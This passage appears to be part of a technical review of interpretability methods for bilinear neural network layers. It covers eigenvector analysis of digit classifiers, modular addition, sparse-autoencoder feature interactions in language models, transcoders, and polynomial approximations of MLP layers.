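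To test how much an eigenvector that looks like a 3 influences whether the model answers "3", Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to construct masks, fixed patterns that they added to every image. They constructed the masks from the weights alone, without running the model. Because eigenvectors for different digits overlap, they shaped each mask to activate one chosen eigenvector without activating the other leading ones, and the resulting mask for a 3 does not look like a 3.

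The masks lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, which served as a control because any large disturbance would cause some errors. With the unshuffled masks, more of the misclassified images were also assigned the intended digit. In a model trained without noise, a mask on only the outer pixels had the same effect, although each of those pixels is lit in fewer than 1% of images. The border patterns in the eigenvectors therefore revealed a real weakness of the classifier.

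### A classifier with a hidden rule

Unlike digit classifiers, the puzzle described in Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* has an official answer against which to check an explanation. In February 2023, Casper labelled MNIST images 0 or 1 by a secret rule, trained a small convolutional network on the labels, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. The challenge was meant to test interpretability on a problem that its practitioners had not chosen for being easy.

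The rule compared each image with one particular handwritten 1. Images very close to it or very far from it got the label 1, and those in between got the label 0. Casper measured closeness by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The network learned the rule with about 96% accuracy.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*, solved the puzzle by first plotting the activations of the network's last 200 neurons over the dataset. The points formed a V, with the images labelled 0 at its corner. They then generated an image that strongly activates each neuron. Of the 200 neurons, 48 detected the target, 31 detected its negative, and 121 did nothing useful. After some trial and error, they found a formula that agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. To check their explanation, they replaced each neuron's activation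 with its activation on another image that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same kind of task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. Plotted as an image, its eigenvector shows the target. Inputs that match the positive part resemble the target and inputs that match the negative part resemble the target's complement, so a single squared projection covers both cases. Two weaker eigenvectors sharpened the decision on the training data and disappeared with more regularisation.

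This is the toy task for which Pearce and colleagues needed biases, and the formula that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found helps to explain why. Let s be the dot product of the image with the target minus a uniform grey. Their formula assigns the label 0 when s lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and 1 otherwise. This is the same as assigning 1 when

(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5²

A bias supplies the shift on the left and the threshold on the right. The formula also fits Casper's rule, because the L1 distance is a constant minus 2s when pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the target is purely black and white. Pearce and colleagues describe the rule in terms of cosine similarity, but the pattern to recover is the same.

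The task is almost ideal for a bilinear layer because the secret rule is very nearly one square and a threshold. The method did not work on Casper's original network, which is not bilinear, so the result does not solve the puzzle as Casper set it. Pearce and colleagues did not need the dataset or Casper's published hint, the target image itself, but they already knew the answer and chose an architecture in which they could find it. Their experiment confirms that the top eigenvector can recover a known computation from weights alone, with far less work than the original solution took.

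### An agent in a maze

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They took a simplified version of IMPALA, a convolutional game-playing network, and replaced its ReLU layers with bilinear ones to make "Bimpala". They trained both networks on four games from ProcGen, a collection of games with program-generated levels: Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball. At the easy setting, Bimpala performed as well as the ReLU version and sometimes better.

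A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image. A bilinear convolution applies two filters and multiplies the results. If the filters cover K × K positions and n channels, one can write the patch under them as a vector with nK² entries, and the algebra of interaction matrices still applies. The eigenvectors are then filters that slide across the image, which Oozeer and colleagues call eigenfilters.

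Oozeer and colleagues used the maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese, to choose an output direction u inside the network. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers on a layer's activations) to detect whether the cheese was at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. Probes on the outputs of the network's residual blocks had an F1 score of about 99%, a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms. They then used singular value decomposition to separate each probe's weights into channel patterns and spatial patterns, and took the strongest channel pattern as u.

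The top positive eigenfilter for this u responded to many parts of the maze, but most strongly to the cheese. The top negative one reduced the response to everything else without erasing the cheese, so together they acted as a cheese detector. This detector covers only part of what the probe used, since the strongest channel pattern explained 30% of the variance in the probe's weights and reaching 90% took 16 patterns. Probes on the bilinear convolutions' outputs within the blocks did much worse, with F1 scores between 0 and 69%, so much of the information about the cheese probably travels along the connections that skip these convolutions.

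Oozeer and colleagues then deleted parts of the agent to see which ones it needed. Keeping only one eigenvector per action in the last fully connected layer left the success rate near 100%, even though the interaction matrices there had many sizeable eigenvalues. In the convolutional layers, the agent regained its full performance with two eigenfilters per channel, but with only one it took wrong turns and needed more steps.

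The second result is weaker than it sounds because each channel is a single product of two filters. Its interaction matrix therefore has rank at most two, so keeping two eigenfilters per channel keeps the whole layer. The test does show that neither the positive nor the negative half is enough alone, but Oozeer and colleagues say that it reveals nothing finer. None of these deletions targeted the cheese detector, so the evidence for it comes from the probe and from pictures of its activations. The researchers also found the eigenfilters hard to interpret without data, and the inputs that activated an eigenvector most strongly were often uninformative.

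### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down by hand the weights of a network that performs this task. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. A squared unit is a bilinear unit in which the rows w and v are equal. The network receives two numbers n and m, each as a list of p entries with a single 1, and scores every possible answer q.

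Each hidden unit works with cosine waves of one frequency, ω = 2πk/p for a whole number k. Its weight for the first number is cos(ωn + φ), its weight for the second is cos(ωm + ψ), and its weight on the answer q is cos(ωq + φ + ψ). The phases φ and ψ are random and differ from unit to unit. Squaring the sum of the two input weights gives two squares and a cross term:

2 cos(ωn + φ) cos(ωm + ψ) = cos(ω(n + m) + φ + ψ) + cos(ω(n − m) + φ − ψ)

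The first wave on the right depends on n and m only through their sum. Multiplying it by the output weight produces the term ½cos(ω(n + m − q)), in which the phases cancel. Every other term still contains a random phase, so these terms roughly cancel over many units. The terms without random phases add up, and all of them peak when q equals n + m modulo p. For example, with p = 5, summing cos(ω(n + m − q)) over k = 1 and k = 2 gives 2 for the correct answer and −½ for every wrong one.

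The cancellation improves with width, so wider networks are more accurate. Gromov's formula also covers any task of the form f₁(n) + f₂(m) modulo p, such as n² + m², but Gromov found no such formula for multiplication.

#### What training finds

Ordinary training produces nearly the same weights as the formula. In Gromov's experiments, the networks first memorised the training examples and only much later answered new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. By then their weights were periodic, and the output phase was approximately the sum of the input phases. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula, because training can adjust the phases, which the formula sets at random.

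Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, offer a reason based on the margin, which is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. They proved that if a network of squared units has at least 4(p − 1) units and the largest possible margin for its weight size, then each active unit uses a single frequency and the network uses every frequency. Other weights also solve the task, but with a smaller margin. Weight size here means a particular norm of the weights, and networks trained with a penalty on that norm came close to the predicted margin.

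A single unit's output does not reliably indicate the answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes combining units as a majority vote, in which evenly spread phases cancel the noise. The paper's network uses the same input weights for both numbers, n and m, which with squared units also produces false peaks at q = 2n and q = 2m. These are half as high as the true peak, so the correct answer still has the highest output.

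#### Waves or a lookup table

Eigenvectors alone might not have revealed this mechanism. The simplest interaction matrix for one answer q has ½ wherever a first number and a second number add up to q, and zeros elsewhere. Half of its eigenvalues are +½ and half are −½. Because so many eigenvalues are equal, the cosine waves are valid eigenvectors, but so are the sums and differences of individual pairs of numbers. The same matrix can therefore be read as a set of waves or as a lookup table with p entries.

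The matrices for the other answers help to distinguish waves from a lookup table. Each of the p matrices turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, so they all share the same frequencies, whereas each answer has its own list of pairs. A lookup table with one unit per pair would also use p² units, while 4(p − 1) are enough for waves. In a trained network, plotting the hidden units' weights shows the cosines directly. Modular addition can therefore be read from the weights, though the eigendecomposition of a single output would not be enough.

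Nema and colleagues compared bilinear and ordinary networks on addition modulo 97 by measuring how evenly each answer's table of scores spreads over the possible Fourier components. An exact solution uses 97 components equally. They report an entropy of about 3.5 for the bilinear model, equivalent to roughly 33 equally strong components, and below 2 for ReLU and sigmoid networks, equivalent to fewer than eight. Because 97 is prime, cos(ω(n + m − q)) is largest at the correct answer q for any single nonzero frequency ω, so a network with few frequencies may have learned the same rule with less redundancy. The low entropies therefore don't support the paper's inference that ReLU and sigmoid networks memorise a few isolated frequencies.

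Squaring made the mechanism easy to derive, but the waves also occur in networks with other activations. Gromov found by experiment that the same weights work with ReLU at a greater width, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability of a correct answer tends to one as the width grows. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron inside a trained transformer whose inputs match Gromov's formula almost perfectly. The mechanism does depend on having many units. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency.

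### From small tasks to larger models

These studies show that training can produce bilinear layers with weights a person can interpret, and that those interpretations can predict the effect of an intervention. They provide less evidence about how often this will happen. Most layers of a large model neither take pixels as input nor output named classes, and the weights alone were already much harder to interpret in the maze agent, where Oozeer and colleagues had to supply a direction from a probe. Researchers have since studied stacks of bilinear layers trained on photographs of house numbers.

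The tasks also tend to have rules that suit products and squares. Nema and colleagues caution that their results on algebraic tasks do not directly imply similar structure in perception or open-ended domains. Even on one arithmetic task, n³ + nm² + m, Gromov's network never got more than 1% of new examples right, so its weights contained no general rule to find.

Casper's second puzzle raises the same possibility for tasks that a network does learn. It used a one-layer transformer and a more irregular rule for labelling pairs of numbers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but did not recover the rule, and they argued that recovering it from the network would be intractable. The network appeared to label each point by interpolating from nearby ones. Casper takes this as a warning against expecting every network to contain a neat program. A bilinear layer that interpolated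 this way might need many eigenvectors.

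## Interactions between sparse-autoencoder features in language models

The inputs and outputs of a language model's layers have no obvious meaning, unlike the pixels and digits of an image classifier. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of bilinear layers to find interpretable features. Each layer's weights then determine how the input features combine to produce the output features.

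### The bilinear tensor in feature coordinates

Recall that input features i and j, with directions fᵢ and fⱼ and activations zᵢ and zⱼ, interact with strength fᵢᵀQfⱼ. For an output feature a, Q is the interaction matrix Qₐ for the output SAE's encoder direction eₐ. In terms of the bilinear tensor, the strength is

Sₐᵢⱼ = fᵢᵀQₐfⱼ = Σₖₗₘ eₐₖ Bₖₗₘ fᵢₗ fⱼₘ

Before the output SAE applies its own activation function, the value of feature a is approximately

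Σᵢ Sₐᵢᵢ zᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ Sₐᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ

The first sum contains the self-interactions, through which a single input feature can affect *a* on its own. The second contains the cross-interactions, which contribute only when both features in a pair are active.

In the smallest model that Pearce and colleagues studied, each SAE has 2,048 features, so every output feature has about 2.1 million distinct interaction strengths. Only 30 input features are active on any one token, which leaves 30 self-interactions and 435 cross-interactions. The sum of these interactions is only as accurate as the input SAE, because the part of the input that the SAE fails to reconstruct also enters the layer and interacts with the features.

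### A circuit for negation

Pearce and colleagues describe one circuit in detail and say that they cherry-picked it. It comes from a 6-layer transformer with bilinear MLP layers, softmax attention and about 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English.

The circuit produces two output features in layer 4, which Pearce and colleagues call not-good and not-bad. Both are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The not-good feature makes words like "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next, and the not-bad feature does the same for "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Their decoder directions are almost exactly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

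The strongest interactions for the not-good feature are between a group of input features that respond to negations and a group that make negative words more likely. Features from different groups have large positive cross-interactions, but the self-interactions in both groups are negligible, so neither group can activate not-good alone. If the story makes "bad" likely and the current word is "not", the layer makes "good" more likely instead. A feature that favours positive words interacts with negation in the opposite direction and lowers the activation of not-good.

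The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are similar in size and opposite in sign, indicating a product. As in the AND example, the two terms cancel when only one of the features is present. If the encoder directions of not-good and not-bad are as opposed as their decoder directions, the same product can activate one feature when it is positive and the other when it is negative.

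Pearce and colleagues also compared the two groups of features with directions that do not come from the SAEs. In the plane of the two eigenvectors, the sentiment features align with the difference between the unembedding directions of "bad" and "good". The negation features align with the layer's input on a text containing only the word "not". These alignments support the labels the researchers gave the features.

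The two eigenvectors alone predict the activation of the not-good feature with a correlation of 0.66 over all inputs and 0.76 when it is active. A correlation of 0.76 corresponds to about 58% of the variance, so the other 510 eigenvectors matter even in this hand-picked case. Pearce and colleagues did not edit the interaction to see whether the model's next word would change, so their analysis explains how the feature arises but not how much the model's predictions depend on it.

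### How many eigenvectors an output feature needs

To test whether other features are as simple, Pearce and colleagues repeated the approximation for output features at about two thirds of the depth of three models. One was the TinyStories model, and the other two, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, were trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Approximations using a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the true activation. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75, and low correlations occurred mostly in features that never became very active.

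These correlations include only inputs on which the feature is active, so they do not test whether the approximation wrongly predicts activity on other inputs. In the negation circuit, the correlation was lower when all inputs were included. The restriction also makes one eigenvector look more sufficient than it is. When both parts of an AND are present, the negative term is close to zero, so omitting it has little effect. The negative term mainly cancels the positive term when only one part is present, and the test excludes most of those inputs.

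The results also depend on how long the SAE trains. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of one layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before. These SAEs had 16 features per dimension, compared with four in the main test. In the table below, "loss recovered" measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's output. The correlations are for two eigenvectors.

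| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The mean correlation more than tripled and was still rising at the end of training, while the usual measures of SAE quality barely changed. With little training, the features fell into two groups, one with high correlations and one with low. The groups merged as training continued.

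The layer's weights were the same throughout, so low rank must also depend on the output directions taken from the SAE. An undertrained direction may be a noisy mixture of things the layer computes, which longer training may separate. Someone who stopped after the shortest run would have seen an acceptable reconstruction error and wrongly concluded that two eigenvectors explain very little.

### What still depends on data

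The interaction strengths are computed from the layer's weights, but the features they connect come from SAEs, which depend on their training text and random starting weights. Different SAEs could therefore give different lists of interactions for the same layer.

Data may also be needed to decide which interactions matter. In the TinyStories model, Qₐ has 131,328 distinct entries, but there are about 16 times as many interaction strengths. Training cannot set them all independently, so many of them must be by-products of others.

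*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, 2026) measures such by-products in an ordinary one-layer transformer. Rewriting the model's 2.9 million parameters as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores gives about 331 million weights. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so it can only make predictions worse. Helpful and harmful weights occur at all sizes, and ranking weights by their effect on the model's outputs, over about 537 million tokens, was more informative than ranking them by size. Deleting the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

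If bilinear layers behave similarly, a table of interaction strengths would be complete, but an analyst would need data to know which entries to read. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding this problem was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which explain a model's output on one prompt at a time. The strongest interactions in the negation circuit did make sense without using data to select them, though that is one chosen example.

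### Gradients and transcoders

Researchers often estimate the connection between two features in an ordinary MLP layer by multiplying the input feature's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the output feature changes with the input feature. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, object that this rate depends on the model's input. For example, finding that a feature for Polish surnames activates some output feature on one text does not show whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

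The gradient also varies with the input in a bilinear layer, but one formula gives it for every input. For input feature i, it is 2 Σⱼ Sₐᵢⱼzⱼ. In the negation circuit, the interaction strengths show that negative sentiment affects the not-good feature, without running any text. Gradients computed only on texts without negation would miss this effect, because they are close to zero for a negative-sentiment feature.

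Dunefsky and colleagues avoid gradients by replacing each MLP layer with a sparse substitute called a transcoder. The direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of the two features' weight vectors, and this dot product is the same for every input. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. Transcoders also work on existing models, while the bilinear method needs a model with bilinear layers.

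A transcoder might represent the negation circuit as a feature that adds a negation signal n to a sentiment signal s and subtracts a threshold, ReLU(n + s − 1). This equals the product ns when each signal is 0 or 1, but when both are 2 it gives 3 instead of 4. A transcoder can therefore match a layer on familiar inputs while computing a different function.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can learn to compute a layer's outputs differently from the layer itself. In the toy model, the layer took the absolute value of each input. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that point, although the layer did not treat it specially. Penalizing differences between the transcoder's gradients and the layer's largely removed the feature. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*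 describes a related failure in a Boolean toy model, where transcoders that write to several layers turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found signs of the problem in 13 published transcoders for larger models. In late layers, about half or more of the feature activations typically came from features that closely match a single neuron of the original layer. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match the layer's gradients. The neurons in these models are gated, and they note that a strongly active gated neuron is nearly bilinear. Its effective input directions are w + v and w − v, where w and v are its two input weight vectors. These are also the eigenvectors of a bilinear hidden unit whose weight rows w and v have equal length.

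### How strongly features interact in ordinary models

Interactions between features would matter less if most of their effects added up. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) appears to support this. Farnik and colleagues trained SAEs on both sides of MLP layers in the Pythia language models, with a penalty that favours few connections between input and output features; the connections were dense without it. They then lowered individual input features by 1, where a typical activation was 2.5. For 97.7% of feature pairs, the gradient predicted the change in the output feature almost exactly, so they describe the mapping as mostly linear.

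But changing one feature at a time cannot rule out products of different features. With all other features fixed, a bilinear layer's output is a quadratic function of zᵢ, and its curvature depends only on the self-interaction Sₐᵢᵢ. The negation circuit has negligible self-interactions, so it would pass the same test even though it computes a product.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active SAE features in one layer for each prompt, removed different subsets of them, and measured the effect on a behaviour such as subject–verb agreement. In many cases, adding up the individual effects explained most of the variation. For agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum left a median of about 2% unexplained. Under the same sampling, it would leave a third unexplained if the effect were a pure product of two features.

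Including pairs of features still improved the ranking of new subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. In an experiment that steered a model with combinations of features, the improvement was larger, from 0.59 to 0.78. These results reflect all the computation from the chosen layer to the output, including attention, so they do not isolate interactions inside an MLP layer. They also concern features already active on a prompt, so a feature that interacts strongly with an absent one would not stand out.

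In a small language model, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) finds that the largest crosscoder feature supplies, on average, only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. A crosscoder is an SAE that covers several layers at once. Training it with a penalty on interactions raised the share to 60% and barely worsened reconstruction. This measure comes from an attempt to prove bounds on the model's error, similar to the guarantees that Pearce and colleagues hope for. The bounds were informative for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

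Another approach is to learn the interactions as part of the SAE. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs activations from single features plus products of two or three features, so that "star" and "coffee" can together produce a direction for "Starbucks". The products capture more than co-occurrence, since the learned interaction weights had almost no correlation with how often features occur together (0.06), compared with 0.82 for the covariances of ordinary SAE features. However, the products describe how features combine within an activation vector. Explaining how a layer computes one feature from others requires the layer's weights. The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues also model activations, but they multiply entries of the activation vector instead of learned features.

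### Attention scores as feature interactions

Ordinary transformers already contain a bilinear function in their attention layers. Before the softmax, an attention head scores how relevant one position (the key) is to another (the query) by computing qᵀW_QK k, where q and k are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and W_QK is a matrix of weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both vectors as sums of SAE features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs:

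Σᵢⱼ zᵢz′ⱼ (fᵢᵀW_QK fⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, and z′ⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key position. Further terms account for biases and reconstruction errors. The formula has the same form as the one for a bilinear layer, except that the matrix need not be symmetric, because the two vectors come from different positions.

Kamath and colleagues used this to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they do not. In the first group, the interaction between "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score, and the one between "red" and "banana" lowers it. The signs are reversed in the second group. As a causal test, they replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones at the inputs to these heads, which changed the model's answer from "Yes"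 to "No". The negation circuit lacks a test of this kind.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the same bilinear function into interpretable low-rank parts. A head produces high scores when query and key features align within one of these parts.

In both cases, the decomposition explains the scores but not the final attention pattern. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the others scored poorly. Kamath and colleagues can see these negative contributions but must still pick out the important ones by hand.

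## Quadratic analysis of models that are not bilinear

An ordinary transformer computes its attention scores with a bilinear function, but its MLP layers are not bilinear, so they have no exact interaction matrices. Researchers have fine-tuned MLP layers into bilinear ones, which changes the model, and have approximated layers with polynomials, which introduces some error. They have also described the activations with quadratic features, but these do not explain how the layers compute those activations.

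### Removing the gate by fine-tuning

A SwiGLU layer is one small step from a bilinear layer. Its gate applies the function

Swish_β(z) = z · sigmoid(βz)

where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Many open models use β = 1, and β = 1.7 comes close to GELU, another common activation function. At β = 0 the sigmoid equals ½ everywhere, so the gate becomes z/2 and the layer is bilinear. One can therefore lower β gradually during further training, which gives the weights time to adapt.

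Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama-1.1B. In the only schedule they tried, they lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million. Compared with the original model given the same training with β fixed, the bilinear model's final loss was about 0.05 higher, or about 5% higher in perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion ran on a single GPU and used about 0.013% as many tokens as the model's pretraining, which used 3 trillion.

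The gradual schedule may not be necessary. In their first paper, Pearce and colleagues also set β to 0 at the start, and after about 105 million tokens this reached the same loss as lowering it slowly. They measured these validation losses on web text:

| Version of TinyLlama | Fine-tuning tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| Original | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
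| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The bilinear versions beat the untouched original because TinyLlama's pretraining text differed from the web text in this test. Comparing against the fine-tuned original is fairer, and that gap fell from 0.156 to 0.06. The fine-tuned original had stopped improving by 105 million tokens, while the bilinear version was still improving at 500 million.

A similar loss does not guarantee a similar mechanism. Loss is an average over a large body of text, so a rare behaviour could change with almost no effect on it. Pearce and colleagues warn that the conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and they recommend both studying and using the bilinear model. Anyone studying it to explain the original model would need separate evidence that the two work alike.

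### How close SwiGLU is to a bilinear layer

For one hidden unit, let a = v·x be the input to the gate and b = w·x the other factor. Expanding the sigmoid around zero gives

swish(a)·b = ½ab + ¼a²b − (1/48)a⁴b + …

The first term is bilinear. The second is cubic, and its ratio to the first is a/2 regardless of b, so it adds 5% when a = 0.1 and 50% when a = 1. For other values of β, the cubic term is ¼βa²b, so it shrinks as β falls.

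| a | swish(a) | Bilinear term only, ½a | With the cubic term, ½a + ¼a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.07 | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0525 | 0.05 | 0.0525 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 2 | 6 |

At a = 4 and a = −4 the cubic term makes the approximation worse. More terms do not help there, because the series converges only when a is between −π and π.

A SwiGLU unit computes roughly ½ab when a is near zero. When a is large and positive, swish(a) is close to a, so the unit computes roughly ab. When a is large and negative, the output is close to zero. The unit is therefore nearly bilinear in each of these ranges, but no single interaction matrix covers all three.

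### Least-squares polynomials

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) leave the model unchanged and look for the polynomial that best matches it. No quadratic matches a ReLU layer on every input, so "best" depends on which inputs are likely. They assume the inputs are Gaussian. Among distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions about the data.

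The linear case is the simplest. Suppose neuron k receives yₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ, where bₖ is a bias. Least squares needs the covariance between the neuron's activation and each input, which Stein's lemma provides for Gaussian inputs:

Cov(σ(yₖ), xⱼ) = Cov(yₖ, xⱼ) · E[σ′(yₖ)]

Here E is the average over inputs and σ′ is the slope of σ. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so its average is the probability pₖ that neuron k is on. The best linear approximation to Pσ(Wx + b) therefore has the matrix P diag(p) W. This is the matrix PW that a linear layer would have, but with each neuron scaled by how often it is on.

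For the quadratic case, Belrose and Rigg treat every product xᵢxⱼ as an extra input and apply least squares again. This requires averages such as E[σ(y)xᵢxⱼ], which involve three related variables. To simplify them, they split each input into a part that y predicts and a remainder, xᵢ = rᵢ + sᵢy + εᵢ. With Gaussian inputs the remainder is independent of y, so multiplying out gives

E[σ(y)xᵢxⱼ] = sᵢsⱼE[σ(y)y²] + (rᵢsⱼ + rⱼsᵢ)E[σ(y)y] + (rᵢrⱼ + Cov(εᵢ, εⱼ))E[σ(y)]

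The printed formula is missing the plus sign in the last bracket. Every average on the right involves only y, and these averages have known formulas for ReLU and GELU. The same approach works for higher degrees and gated layers.

For SwiGLU without biases, and with inputs centred on zero, the quadratic part of a quadratic fit is exactly ½ab, the same layer that remains at β = 0 in the fine-tuning method. This is because swish(a)·b is the sum of ½ab, which stays the same when x changes sign, and ½ab·tanh(a/2), which changes sign with x. The fit can capture only a linear trend in the second term, so that term adds nothing to the quadratic part.

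#### The two-neuron layer again

The small ReLU layer from the start of the report, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows what such an approximation keeps and loses. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear approximation is x₂, which wrongly suggests that x₁ is irrelevant. The best quadratic one is

y ≈ x₂ + 0.56x₁x₂

The new term shows that x₁ does matter, because it changes the effect of x₂. Adding the term also raises the share of variance explained from 73% to 97%.

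But the approximation loses the layer's on-off behavior. At x₁ = −5 and x₂ = 1, both neurons are off and the true output is 0, while the approximation gives −1.8. Such inputs are so rare under the assumed distribution that they barely affect the 97% figure. An analyst who took the formula to be the mechanism would describe a product instead of two neurons that switch on and off, and would make wrong predictions on the unusual inputs for which weight-based explanations are most attractive.

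### Tests on digits and language models

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. They modelled the images as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit, because people find it hard to tell its samples from real digits.

The linear fit had a closed form, but the exact quadratic fit was too large to compute. The 784 pixels form 307,720 products, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the formula for independent standard normal pixels, where this matrix is diagonal, and improved the coefficients by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. The resulting quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the trained network's outputs. This result is for one small network on imitation digits, and a quadratic fit to the two-neuron layer explains a similar share of the variance without reproducing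 the layer's switches.

The fits also showed how the network changed during training. Between about 500 and 4,000 steps, the linear approximation became much worse, while the quadratic one stayed about as accurate. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network was learning mostly quadratic structure in this period. The leading eigenvector for the digit 3 came to resemble a 3, then developed visual artefacts as the network overfitted.

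One experiment tested whether the approximations capture what the network relies on by removing a few directions from every test image. Removing four reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing ten reduced it nearly to chance, although people could still read the digits. The directions came from the linear approximation, so the result confirms that the network depends on them, but not that the quadratic approximation has found the right interactions between pixels.

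#### MLP layers in transformers

Results for language models are less encouraging. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted linear maps to the MLP layers of three small models, using real text instead of Gaussian inputs. The share of variance these maps explained ranged from 22% to over 99%, even within GPT-2. Adding a rank-16 quadratic term to each map typically explained less than one further percentage point, and at most 13. The gains were also small in llama-160m, which has SwiGLU layers.

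This does not rule out a quadratic layer, because a rank of 16 is very low. The SwiGLU layers in llama-160m have 3,072 hidden units each, and a rank-16 probe could fail to predict even an exactly bilinear layer of that size. Whipp therefore describes the unexplained part as "higher-order or distributed structure".

Whipp's experiments also illustrate why variance explained is a poor guide to how much an approximation harms a model's predictions. Replacing the eleventh MLP layer of Pythia-160m with its best linear map raised perplexity by 12, though the map explained 86% of the variance. In GPT-2, the corresponding map explained only 67%, but perplexity rose by 5.5. The comparison is rough because the two models start from different perplexities. Variance explained can mislead because the model does not use all variance equally and because a few outputs with very large values can dominate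 the measure.

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) subtracted the best linear map in GPT-2 and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the remainder, using the tenth of tokens where it was largest. The polynomials explained at most 6% of the remaining variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. A shortage of data may explain some of the failure, because the fit used about 7,000 tokens with inputs compressed to 50 dimensions, and a full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients.

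Balogh's explanation is that the layers switch between different computations. In layer 11, seven neurons are on for most tokens. An eighth neuron is active on 0.5% of tokens when all seven are on, and on 94.7% when none are. Removing the MLP layer raises perplexity by 10% in the first case and 43% in the second. A low-degree polynomial would blur such a switch, as in the two-neuron layer. Neither Whipp nor Balogh fitted an unrestricted quadratic to all 768 input dimensions, so their results are mainly evidence against small quadratic approximations.

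### Quadratic features of activations

The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues avoid the problem of approximating a layer because they model only its activations. Recall that they reconstruct the matrix xxᵀ instead of the activation vector x, with one interaction matrix Qₖ per feature:

zₖ = xᵀQₖx, and xxᵀ ≈ Σₖ zₖQₖ

The autoencoder therefore has to learn which parts of the activation vector vary together. In the small Qwen 3.5 model, x has 1,024 entries and xxᵀ has about a million. Training never has to construct this matrix, because the squared error equals

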